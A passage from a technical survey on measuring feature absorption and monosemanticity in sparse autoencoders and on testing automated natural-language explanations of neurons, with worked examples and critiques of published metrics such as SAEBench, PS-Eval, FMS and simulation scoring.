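2. They collect the words on which all main latents are silent even though the residual-stream probe is correct. If there are more than 200, they take a random sample of 200.
3. For each of these words, they estimate how much each latent contributes to the correct answer, using a gradient-based approximation to switching it off.
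4. They count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and lowers $m$ by at least 1.0 more than the runner-up.
5. They divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 words that start with S. The main latents fire on 800 of them, and in 120 of the other 200, one dominant latent accounts for the S. The absorption rate is then 120 out of 1,000, or 12%.

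The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at examples, and report that nearby values give similar results. On Gemma Scope, absorption was more common in autoencoders that were wider or had a lower L0, with no obvious pattern across layers. It also occurred in autoencoders the researchers trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, so it isn't limited to one model or one team's training.

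These rates are probably too low. The rule ignores words on which a main latent fires weakly and words for which several latents share the letter. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, attention copies the first letter from the word to the position where the model gives its answer, so switching off a latent at the word no longer affects the answer.

### A rule for every layer

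Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, replaced the switching-off step with a calculation on the vectors themselves. Let $u$ be the probe's direction with length one, $f_i$ the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder direction. The latent then adds

$$c_i = f_i\,(d_i \cdot u)$$

to the reconstruction along the letter's direction. Let $M$ be the sum of $c_i$ over the main latents and $A$ the sum over all other latents for which it is positive. If the probe classifies the word correctly and $M$ is smaller than the amount of the letter's direction in the original vector, $x \cdot u$, the word's absorption score is

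$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

and otherwise it is zero. The autoencoder's score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

This works in every layer because it doesn't depend on the model's answer. It also counts partial absorption in proportion to its size. In the toy example where the parent's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1, the child's latent supplied the other 0.78 of the parent's direction. The original rule doesn't count this as absorption because the main latent is on, while the new one gives it a score of 0.78.

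However, the score no longer shows that the model uses the absorbing latent. The rule can require the other latents to supply a minimum share of the letter's direction and to have a minimum similarity to the probe, but Karvonen and colleagues set both limits so low that they exclude nothing. As a result, if the main latents supply 90% of the direction and many unrelated latents together add another 15%, the word gets a score of 14%, even though no latent has taken over the main latents' role.

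### Covered misses and plain misses

When latent 1085 fires in place of latent 6510, the autoencoder's code still contains the letter S, so someone who read both latents would detect that the word starts with S. In a plain miss, the main latent does not fire and no other latent supplies the letter, so combining latents cannot recover it. The letter is then only in the part of the original vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

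A miss of either kind lowers the main latent's recall by the same amount, but the remedies differ. For covered misses, the remedy is a way to find the absorbing latents, and there may be one for nearly every common word. Plain misses need a better autoencoder or a probe on the original activations.

Chanin and colleagues offer absorption as only a partial explanation for low recall, so plain misses may account for some of the rest.

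The original rule distinguishes covered misses from plain ones fairly well, because it counts only misses where some latent has a large effect on the answer. With the settings in *SAEBench*, the new rule can score a plain miss as complete absorption. If the main latents are inactive, $M$ is zero and the score is $A/A$, or 100%, even if the other latents supply only 5% of the letter's direction. Requiring the other latents to supply a substantial share of the direction would solve this, and some later work adds this requirement.

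### Autoencoders designed to absorb less

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven architectures on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each trained on the same 500 million tokens. With about 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka autoencoder had the least absorption and the plain ReLU autoencoder the most. They reported a 30% to 40% advantage for Matryoshka on absorption and on a separate test of removing unwanted correlations. Absorption got worse with more latents in every architecture, but only slightly in Matryoshka. At an L0 above 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the others.

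The tradeoff was that Matryoshka had worse reconstruction. At an L0 below 100, four of the other designs (BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated) preserved the model's predictions better. The same tradeoff appeared on the synthetic benchmark, where Matryoshka had the best latents but poor reconstruction.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) propose a different remedy, SASA. They argue that some features need several dimensions. For instance, the months form a ring in the activations of Mistral-7B, an open language model, and no single direction can represent a ring. SASA therefore sorts its latents into small groups and switches whole groups on or off. Within an active group, latents can take any value without extra penalty, so training does not favor silencing any of them.

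They compared SASA with three other designs on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. Each autoencoder had 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120, which for SASA means 20 active groups of six. The table gives averages over three training runs. A case counts as full absorption when all the main latents are inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the letter's direction. Mean absorption also includes partial cases. The last column shows how well the model predicts text from the reconstruction. A score of 100% means it predicts as well as with the original activations, and 0% means it predicts as badly as with the activations set to zero.

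| Autoencoder | Mean absorption, letters | Full absorption, letters | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 22.8% | 99.6% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 21.4% | 99.7% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 35.0% | 99.6% |
| SASA | 11.3% | 8.7% | 98.7% |

SASA more than halved full absorption, but it damaged the model's predictions at least three times as much as any of the others did (1.3% against 0.3% or 0.4%). Its advantage also depends on the settings, since BatchTopK had slightly less absorption on both measures at an L0 of 60. On Mistral-7B, SASA reduced full absorption from 17.0% to 4.4%, but it was compared with a published ReLU autoencoder that had twice as many latents, twice as much training data and an L0 of 285 instead of 80.

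Matryoshka did worst here but best in *SAEBench*. The two studies used different language models and thresholds, so their scores aren't comparable, and it isn't clear which difference matters. The model may well matter, since Karvonen and colleagues also saw quite different patterns on Pythia-160M, which they attribute to small models being worse at things like spelling. The effect of L0 is inconsistent too. On Gemma, a higher L0 went with less absorption, but on GPT-2, raising L0 from 60 to 240 increased mean absorption from 9.1% to 32.4% for BatchTopK and from 17.9% to 52.1% for Matryoshka. For now, any claim that one architecture reduces absorption applies only to the models and settings tested.

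### From spelling to meaning

Chanin and colleagues are less concerned about first-letter latents than about latents meant to track bias or deception, where there would be no word list to reveal the missed cases. Absorption requires only that one property imply another, and many concepts are related this way. For example, being a pig implies being a mammal, and being in India implies being in Asia.

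Dalili and Mahdavi tested this with ten families of words, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals, as they occur in ordinary text. At an L0 of 120, mean absorption was 46% to 55% for the three standard designs and 24% for SASA, so absorption isn't limited to spelling. These figures don't show that absorption is worse for meaning than for spelling, because the text and probes differ from those in the letter test. The researchers also scored each SASA group as one unit here, but scored the latents in each group separately in the letter test.

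Scoring whole groups probably accounts for part of SASA's success. With groups of two instead of six, its family absorption rose to 43%, close to Matryoshka's 46%. A larger unit misses fewer cases, but it may also respond to more than one context. One SASA group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, so as a detector of weekdays it would have high recall and low precision. Still, a linear classifier using the values inside one group could tell which member of a family was present 86% of the time, compared with 69% for up to six latents of the best standard autoencoder. But to qualify for this test, a unit needed a precision of only 20% for its family.

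Weekdays and colours are still like first letters in that a single word is usually enough to identify them. "Short" always starts with S, so a latent for "short" can absorb the "starts with S" feature without ever being wrong. A latent for "table" could not absorb "French" in the same way, because the word also appears in English. If absorption works as it does in the toy data, a latent for French should be most likely to miss words that rarely occur outside French, such as "nous", and less likely to miss ambiguous ones. The Arabic script latent's failure to fire on *al-* fits this pattern, but one example is weak evidence.

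Measuring absorption is less reliable for many contexts defined by meaning. Both rules for absorption start from words that the probe classifies correctly, which requires knowing the right answer. One can check every first letter against the spelling, but people may disagree about whether a sentence is deceptive. If a latent does not activate on a sentence that a probe classifies as deceptive, either the latent or the probe could be wrong.

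## Scores for how well features separate many concepts

Precision and recall describe one unit and one context. To choose between two autoencoders, or to judge whether latents are generally better than neurons, researchers want a single score for thousands of units. Several such scores have appeared since 2025. They define monosemanticity differently, and none can be converted directly into precision and recall.

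### Pairs of sentences with an ambiguous word

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents separate the different meanings of a word. For example, "space" is the same token in a sentence about astronauts and in one about the gap between someone's teeth. Their benchmark, PS-Eval, has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For each pair, the researchers check whether the latent with the highest activation on the shared word is the same in both sentences.

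A positive is therefore a pair of sentences, not a token:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same top latent | True positive | False positive |
| Different top latents | False negative | True negative |

Precision is the share of pairs with the same top latent in which the word has the same meaning. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top latent. Specificity, in the statistical sense, is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top latents. A latent that fires on every "space" and on nothing else has perfect precision for that word when we count tokens, but in PS-Eval it produces a false positive whenever it is the top latent for two different meanings of the word.

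Two useless autoencoders help in reading the results. If the top latent were random, it would almost never be the same twice, so specificity would be close to 100%, recall close to zero and accuracy 50%. If the top latent were always the same one, recall would be 100%, specificity zero, and precision and accuracy 50%, which gives an F1 of 0.67. These are the results for three publicly available autoencoders:

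| Language model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66% | 60% | 94% | 38% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-70M | 51% | 51% | 72% | 32% | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 51% | 74% | 30% | 0.60 |

For Gemma 2 2B, the two sentences have the same top latent in 74% of the same-meaning pairs and in 70% of the different-meaning pairs. The top latent therefore carries almost no information about the meaning.

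The autoencoder may still have latents for the different meanings. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning. For example, the strongest latent might respond to "space" in any sense and the second strongest only to outer space. The two together would distinguish the meanings, but PS-Eval uses only the strongest.

The researchers also trained their own autoencoders on GPT-2 Small and ranked the architectures by F1, with ReLU first, JumpReLU second and TopK third. ReLU had the highest F1 in layers 4 and 6, but the order of the other two is doubtful. In layer 4, one JumpReLU version had an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 99.5%, which is almost what a top latent that never changes would score. A TopK autoencoder with 384 active latents had a lower F1, 0.66, but its precision was 69% and its recall 62%.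 On a balanced set, that means an accuracy of about 67%, compared with 50% for the JumpReLU version. In layer 6, though, the same TopK design had a precision of only 52%. Except for a TopK version with 96 active latents, these autoencoders had an L0 (531 for ReLU) well above the range of 25 to 100 that worked best for first letters on Gemma 2 2B, so the ranking may not hold for sparser autoencoders.

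Accuracy in layer 4 rose from 60% to 67% as the researchers increased the number of latents from 8 to 64 times the number of dimensions, then fell slightly at 128 times. Specificity improved from about layer 6 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers onwards, and was much higher for autoencoders trained on the attention output than for those trained on the MLP output or the residual stream. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish meanings. They may be right, but the random autoencoder shows that specificity also rises when the top latent varies more from sentence to sentence. The attention autoencoder had a lower F1 than the other two, which suggests that some of its extra variation was unrelated to meaning.

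### Is the concept in one latent?

Ambiguous words are a narrow test. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, propose a score for any concept that comes with labelled prompts, the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS). They train a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one latent's activation with a threshold. The first question uses the most informative latent. The score needs three kinds of accuracy:

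- $a_0$ is the accuracy of the best latent alone.
- $a_1$ is the accuracy of the best remaining latent after the first one has gone.
- $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the accuracies of deeper and deeper trees, which can combine more latents.

From these they calculate

$$\text{local} = 2(a_0 - a_1), \qquad \text{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_0)$$

$$\text{FMS} = a_0 \times \frac{\text{local} + \text{global}}{2}$$

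and average the result over concepts. The local part is high if no other latent can replace the best one, and the global part is high if adding latents doesn't help. A concept that one latent detects perfectly and no other latent detects at all has an $a_0$ of 1, an $a_1$ of 0.5 (a coin toss) and an FMS of 1.

In one example, a published autoencoder for Llama 3 8B scores 0.34. Its best latent classifies 75% of the prompts correctly. The local part of the score is 0.10, so the next best latent still reaches 70% on its own. The global part is 0.79, so the deeper trees are on average 21 percentage points more accurate than the single latent. The autoencoder therefore represents the concept across many latents rather than in one.

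Latents with different precision and recall can have the same accuracy. With equal numbers of positive and negative prompts, accuracy is the average of recall and the true-negative rate. A latent that fires on half of the positives and none of the negatives has an accuracy of 75%, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. A latent that fires on all of the positives and half of the negatives also has an accuracy of 75%, but with a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%. Only the first would count as monosemantic under the working definition.

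An autoencoder with no information about a concept still gets an FMS of 0.25, which isn't far below 0.34. Every accuracy is 50%, so the local part is 0 and the global part is 1. A concept that is present but spread across many latents can score even lower. For example, if the two best latents each reach 60% accuracy and the deeper trees average 95%, the FMS is about 0.20.

Duplicate latents also lower the score. Two identical latents, each with perfect precision and recall, would get an FMS of only 0.5, because either can replace the other. The base64 latents of Bricken and colleagues, which divide one context between them, would also score poorly. The FMS mainly measures whether a concept has a single dedicated latent. It doesn't measure whether that latent also fires on things outside the labelled prompts, which matters more for monosemanticity in the usual sense.

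Härle and colleagues also trained a guided autoencoder, whose loss has an extra term that ties one chosen latent to each labelled concept. On toxicity, writing style and private information, it had a much higher FMS than an ordinary autoencoder. This is a sensible approach for someone who already knows which contexts matter, but it gives up the main attraction of ordinary autoencoders, their ability to find contexts that nobody thought to label.

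### Latents against ordinary probes

If labels are available, one can also train a linear probe on the original activations, without an autoencoder. Probes did better than single latents on both the synthetic features and first letters, but they used the whole activation vector. The low FMS above suggests that combining latents could close much of the gap.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on combinations of latents and compared them with ordinary methods under four difficult conditions: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. A small set of meaningful latents ought to help in these conditions because it gives a classifier less room to pick up accidental patterns. Classifiers trained on latents sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to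 a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve on the ordinary methods alone.

This is fairly strong evidence against using current autoencoders to build better detectors for known contexts. It is weaker evidence about monosemanticity, because a latent can have perfect precision for a narrow context, such as base64 that encodes ordinary text, and still be useless for detecting any of the categories in a classification dataset.

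### How far apart the activations are

The scores so far depend on which latent is strongest or whether an activation is above a threshold. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, argue that this discards useful information, since a unit may respond to several concepts at clearly different strengths. They began with a simpler count. They listed the 80 units with the highest mean activation for each concept and counted how many were on every list. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% among the neurons of Gemma 2 2B (here, the coordinates of its hidden state) and about 18% among 16,000 latents.

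Their main score compares whole distributions. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a unit's activations on concept $i$, let $M$ be the average of the $k$ distributions, and let $H$ be the entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. The unit's score is the normalised Jensen–Shannon distance

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

It is 0 if the unit behaves identically on all concepts and 1 if no two distributions overlap. They average $D$ over all units in a layer. The text came from five datasets, with 4 to 14 classes each, and the autoencoders from Gemma Scope:

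| Dataset | Neurons | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (4 classes) | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics (4) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories (14) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities (7) | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

Latents scored higher than neurons on every dataset, and the larger autoencoder scored higher than the smaller one. The gain was smallest for emotions, the classes with the least obvious vocabulary.

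A high score doesn't imply that a unit responds to only one concept. For example, a unit could fire on every news article, at a strength of 2 for world news, 4 for sports, 6 for business and 8 for science. The four distributions don't overlap, so $D$ is 1, but the unit's precision for each topic is 25% if the topics are equally common. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this because they hold that such a unit may still count as monosemantic, though the rest of this literature uses the word differently.

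The formula also scores a perfect detector of one topic too low. A latent that always fires at the same strength on sports, and is silent otherwise, behaves identically on the other three topics, so its $D$ would be only about 0.64 if silence counted as a value. The researchers therefore set $D$ to 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to one concept, but this also gives a perfect score to a latent that fires on a single sports article and misses thousands of others.

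Rare latents might also score high by chance. Suppose a latent fires on eight articles, two from each topic, at eight different strengths. The researchers estimate the distributions with histograms. If the bins are narrow enough to separate the eight values, no two topics overlap and $D$ is 1, even though the firing has nothing to do with the topic. Autoencoders have many latents that rarely fire, and larger autoencoders usually have more. Some of the advantage in the table could come from this, and recomputing the score with shuffled topic labels would show how much.

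### Similar images

All of these scores need labelled concepts. Without labels, one can instead check whether the inputs that activate a unit resemble each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) does this for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Images suit this method because, unlike most tokens, they can be understood without their surroundings.

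A separate image model turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of the vectors for images $n$ and $m$. The researchers rescale a unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If $a_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$, the unit's MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity of all pairs, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit:

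$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

(The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. That would put every rarely active unit near zero, whereas the published scores go up to 1.00, so the weighted average is probably what the researchers computed.)

A small invented example shows how this relates to precision and recall. A collection has 1,000 images, of which ten show koalas. Two koala images have a similarity of 0.9 and any other two images a similarity of 0.1. Four units fire as follows:

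| Unit fires on | MS | Precision for koalas | Recall for koalas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten koalas | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| Two of the ten koalas | 0.90 | 100% | 20% |
| All ten koalas and ten unrelated images, equally strongly | 0.29 | 50% | 100% |
| All ten koalas, and ten unrelated images at a tenth of the strength | 0.75 | 50% | 100% |

In the third row, 45 of the 190 pairs of images are pairs of koalas, so the score is (45 × 0.9 + 145 × 0.1) / 190, or 0.29. In the fourth row, a koala paired with an unrelated image has a weight of 0.1, and a pair of unrelated images has a weight of 0.01, so the score rises to 0.75.

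The first two units have the same score, although the second misses eight koalas out of ten. The score can't reflect recall because images that don't activate the unit have a weight of zero. False positives do affect the score, but mostly when their activations are strong, so the last two units have very different scores despite having the same precision at a threshold of zero. The MS is therefore closest to a precision weighted by activation, except that it uses resemblance between images instead of a named context.

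To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed 71 people the 16 images that most strongly activate each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. The majority vote agreed with the score on 79% of 1,000 pairs. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and more than 90% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score therefore roughly matches what people see, but they saw only the strongest examples, which can look far more uniform than the rest of a unit's activations, as with the "prime factors" neuron.

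The comparison with CLIP's own neurons is less convincing than it first appears. The neurons averaged 0.0135 in all five layers tested, with almost no variation between neurons, while the latents of an autoencoder no wider than the last layer averaged 0.16. The neurons' nearly identical scores suggest that the metric isn't measuring their selectivity at all. These neurons have both positive and negative activations, so after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, a neuron's typical activation is somewhere around the middle. Most images then get substantial weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of the whole collection. A latent is zero on most images, so its score depends only on the few that activate it. A fairer test would use only the extremes of each neuron's activation, since Tigges and colleagues found that these account for most of the influence of neurons in a language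 model.

Comparisons among autoencoders are more informative. In one series, reducing L0 from 50 active latents to one raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.37 but lowered the share of variance explained from 75% to 31%. As width increased, the best latent's score rose steadily, reaching 1.00 at 64 times the original width, while the average score peaked at about four times. A score of 1.00 requires the activating images to be almost identical, so those best latents may respond to little more than a few near-duplicate photographs.

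### Scores that need no second model

The MS also depends on the model used to measure similarity. With another CLIP model, the neurons that scored 0.0135 score 0.48, because that model gives most pairs of images a fairly high similarity. An MS of 0.5 can therefore be good or worthless, depending on the model. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) includes a safeguard, recomputing the score with shuffled image vectors. Most of the latents in that study scored well above this shuffled baseline.

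Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, remove the second model altogether. They describe each image by the set of latents that fire on it, where firing means exceeding the latent's mean activation in training. If $B_n$ and $B_m$ are the sets for two images, their similarity is

$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cap B_m| + \alpha\,|B_n \setminus B_m| + \beta\,|B_m \setminus B_n|}$$

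The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed this index for human judgements of similarity. The researchers set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, so the index is the number of shared latents divided by the number of latents in at least one of the sets. A latent's Tversky Monosemanticity Score is the average index over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which it fires. The idea is that a latent for bird wings will tend to fire together with latents for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic latent will fire with a wider variety of latents.

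They compared the Tversky score with the MS on autoencoders for three image models. The average similarity of two images was 0.07 when measured with DINOv3, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.52 with CLIP, and the MS values followed the same order. The Tversky scores differed much less between models. For DINOv3, where the MS is least inflated, the two scores correlated above 0.75 in 16 of 18 autoencoders. The scores still differed on some individual latents. For example, one that responds to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food had an MS of about 0.3 but a Tversky score of only 0.05.

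The Tversky score can also mislead, because it can be low for a latent that detects a single concept if that concept appears alongside many different things. Suppose ten latents fire on each image. A flawless detector of the colour red fires on roses, buses and flags, and two such images may have no other latent in common. Their similarity is then 1/19, or about 0.05, the same as the score of the jumbled latent above. A latent for French would have this problem in text, since French passages can be about anything. The score can also be too high, since a latent that responds to both birds and branches would look coherent if the two usually appeared together. As with the MS, a latent that fires on two of ten koalas is not penalised for the eight it misses.

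### Averages over unequal units

Once every unit has a score, one still has to combine them. The usual method is a plain average, in which a latent that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as one that fires on every sentence. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that a few latents account for much more of the total activation than the rest. They define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the sum of all activations,

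$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

and measured it in hundreds of autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 latents. In the median autoencoder, the ten latents that fire most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input. In some autoencoders they supplied more than 30%. The most dominant latents were also less interpretable than the others and more often had near-duplicates.

A plain average therefore makes an autoencoder look better than it will seem to its users, because the latents they see most often are among the worst. Lower L0 tended to go with higher dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture for GPT-2 Small. Zhang and Wang suggest that a stricter sparsity constraint may sometimes concentrate activations in a few strong latents and silence the weaker ones, rather than split activations into finer features. If so, some of the gains in average monosemanticity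 from greater sparsity would come from latents that contribute little to the reconstruction.

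## Verbal explanations tested as predictions of firing

A verbal explanation such as "words ending in 'amy'" describes what a particular latent responds to, which a single score for a whole autoencoder can't do. It also predicts which tokens the unit will fire on, so one can check it against the unit's activations. If the predictions are wrong, the unit may respond to several unrelated contexts that no short explanation could cover, or the explanation may be a bad description of a clear unit. In an example from *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, GPT-4 described one neuron as "words ending in 'amy'" under one prompt and as "adjectives related to texture" under another, presumably because of words like "creamy". The first description got a rating of 4.2 and the second got 2.6.

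### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the writing and the checking of explanations. They applied their method to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure for each neuron:

1. GPT-2 XL processes 50,000 passages, and the researchers keep the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly.
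2. GPT-4, as the explainer, reads such passages together with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation.
3. GPT-4, now as the simulator, reads only the explanation and some test passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
4. The researchers calculate the correlation between predicted and real activations.

If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$, $s_i$ the predicted one, and a bar denotes an average over all test tokens, the score is

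$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

An explanation scores 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The result depends heavily on the test passages. Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random passages may contain no firing at all. Bills and colleagues therefore also calculated a "top-and-random" score, for which half of the passages are among those where the neuron fires most strongly and the other half are random. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues also chose this score because a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, and they wanted to know whether the method would work if polysemanticity were solved. The score therefore mainly measures how well an explanation fits a neuron's strongest behaviour, and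 a high score is weak evidence that the neuron has no other behaviour.

Even so, OpenAI's announcement of the work, which has the same title, reports that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those written by humans, so some of the low scores were due to the explainer.

Another experiment suggests that the neurons were responsible too. Bills and colleagues searched for directions in activation space that were easier to explain, by repeatedly writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it. In layer 10, these directions averaged a top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The explainer was the same, so the choice of unit must matter a great deal. However, the search optimised the score itself, so part of the directions' advantage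 may come from weaknesses in the score.

### An audit of the best explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the highest-scoring explanations. They randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons (0.6% of the total) that had a score of at least 0.8. They interpreted each explanation as the claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string that fits the explanation and on no other string.

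The researchers built two test sets for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. If the neuron doesn't fire on one of them, the explanation predicted a firing that didn't occur. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fits the explanation. If it doesn't, the explanation failed to predict a firing. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and excluded the wrong and ambiguous ones.

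On average, the explanations had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. These figures treat the explanation as the predictor, so precision and recall change places if we treat the neuron as the detector, as in the earlier tests on Arabic or French:

| Question | Result | Name in the audit | Name with the neuron as detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the strings that fit the explanation, on what share does the neuron fire? | 0.64 | Precision | Recall |
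| Of the strings on which the neuron fires, what share fits the explanation? | 0.50 | Recall | Precision |

The average neuron had a recall of 64% and a precision of 50% for the context named in its explanation, even though these neurons were among the best explained in the model. By the working definition, the average neuron in the sample is far from monosemantic for that context.

The figures don't directly describe ordinary text, because neither test set follows the frequencies of a corpus. In the first set, a rare colour word such as "magenta" counts as much as "white". For the second set, one of the prompts that Huang and colleagues publish has GPT-3.5 pick out the five of 20 different words that fit the explanation "color-related words". A neuron that fired on all 20 would have a precision of 25%, but its precision in running text could be much higher if "white" and "blue" caused most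 of its firings there. With a threshold of zero, weak firings also count, and strong ones might fit the explanations better, as they did for the Arabic script latent.

Within the sample, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1, so one can't use the score to pick the most accurate explanations from among the highest-scoring ones. All 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, so the score may still distinguish a neuron at 0.9 from one at 0.1. Luck may also have contributed to the low correlation. Each score was based on a handful of passages, and some of the top 0.6% of 307,200 neurons will have been selected because their passages happened to suit the explanation.

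As a baseline, the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, which gave an F1 of zero. They also tested whether several neurons with similar explanations would do better together, and trained a linear probe on their activations. F1 rose from 0.60 for one neuron to 0.73 for 16. But a probe on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so by then the explanations contributed very little to the choice of neurons. (When Huang and colleagues intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the explained concepts had a causal effect through them.)

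### How a half-wrong explanation can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to show how an explanation can get a high simulation score despite such poor results. The neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The five strongest all contain "2000", and the explanation correctly predicts that the neuron fires there. The mistake shows up only if one of the ten passages contains "2001".

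If $p$ is the share of passages in the corpus that contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, this is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the random passages contain no counterexample, so the explanation can get a perfect score of 1.

A single counterexample would lower the correlation only slightly. Suppose each of the five strongest passages contains "2000" once, and one random passage contains "2001". The simulator then predicts six firings, five of which occur, and the correlation is still about √(5/6), or 0.91.

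The calculation does not account for the possibility that the strongest passages also contain "2001", which is quite likely for two neighbouring years. If four of the five did, the score would drop to about 0.74, too low for the neuron to have qualified for the audit. The example works best for pairs of strings that rarely occur together.

The audit's first test set would reveal the mistake, since about half of the strings that fit the explanation contain "2001". The neuron has 100% precision but only 50% recall for the context "2000 or 2001". By the square-root formula for rare events, its correlation with that context over the whole corpus would be about √0.5, or 0.71, if both years were equally common. The fault therefore lies in the choice of passages rather than in the use of a correlation. The neuron is not at fault either, since its precision and recall are both 100% for the context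 "2000".

The top-and-random score can also miss that a unit responds to two unrelated things. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on "2000" and weakly on "pizza". The passages that activate it most strongly all contain "2000". If one passage in 200 contains "pizza", there is about a 97.5% chance that none of the five random passages does, so the explanation "2000" would usually get a perfect score.

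### Bad explanations and mixed neurons

Huang and colleagues examined 100 explanations that had failed to predict some of their neuron's firings. In at least six cases, the neuron also fired on the opposite of what the explanation named. GPT-4 had explained one neuron as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "negligible" and "drastic" before "impact", and the neuron's activations had similar distributions for both kinds of sentence. A neuron that responds to descriptions of a change's size, whether small or large, would behave this way, and a better explanation could show that such a neuron is monosemantic.

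Another neuron was explained as "days of the week". This explanation is too narrow, because the neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and too broad, because it tended not to fire on days that did not follow "on". The neuron seems to respond largely to words that follow "on", a grammatical pattern rather than a topic.

In most cases, though, the neuron fired on inputs that were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept. We would expect this from a polysemantic neuron whose explanation covers only one of its contexts. A better explainer could list the other contexts, but the neuron would still be polysemantic.

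Vague wording also makes it hard to decide what is at fault. Over 30% of the explanations for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". It isn't clear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta or flour, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts firing on a question mark. How such explanations are interpreted changes the measured precision and recall. Explanations about the form of a word are easier to interpret, and the neurons fired on 78% of the strings that fit them, compared with 62% for all other explanations. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium than English.

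### Explanations as patterns of tokens

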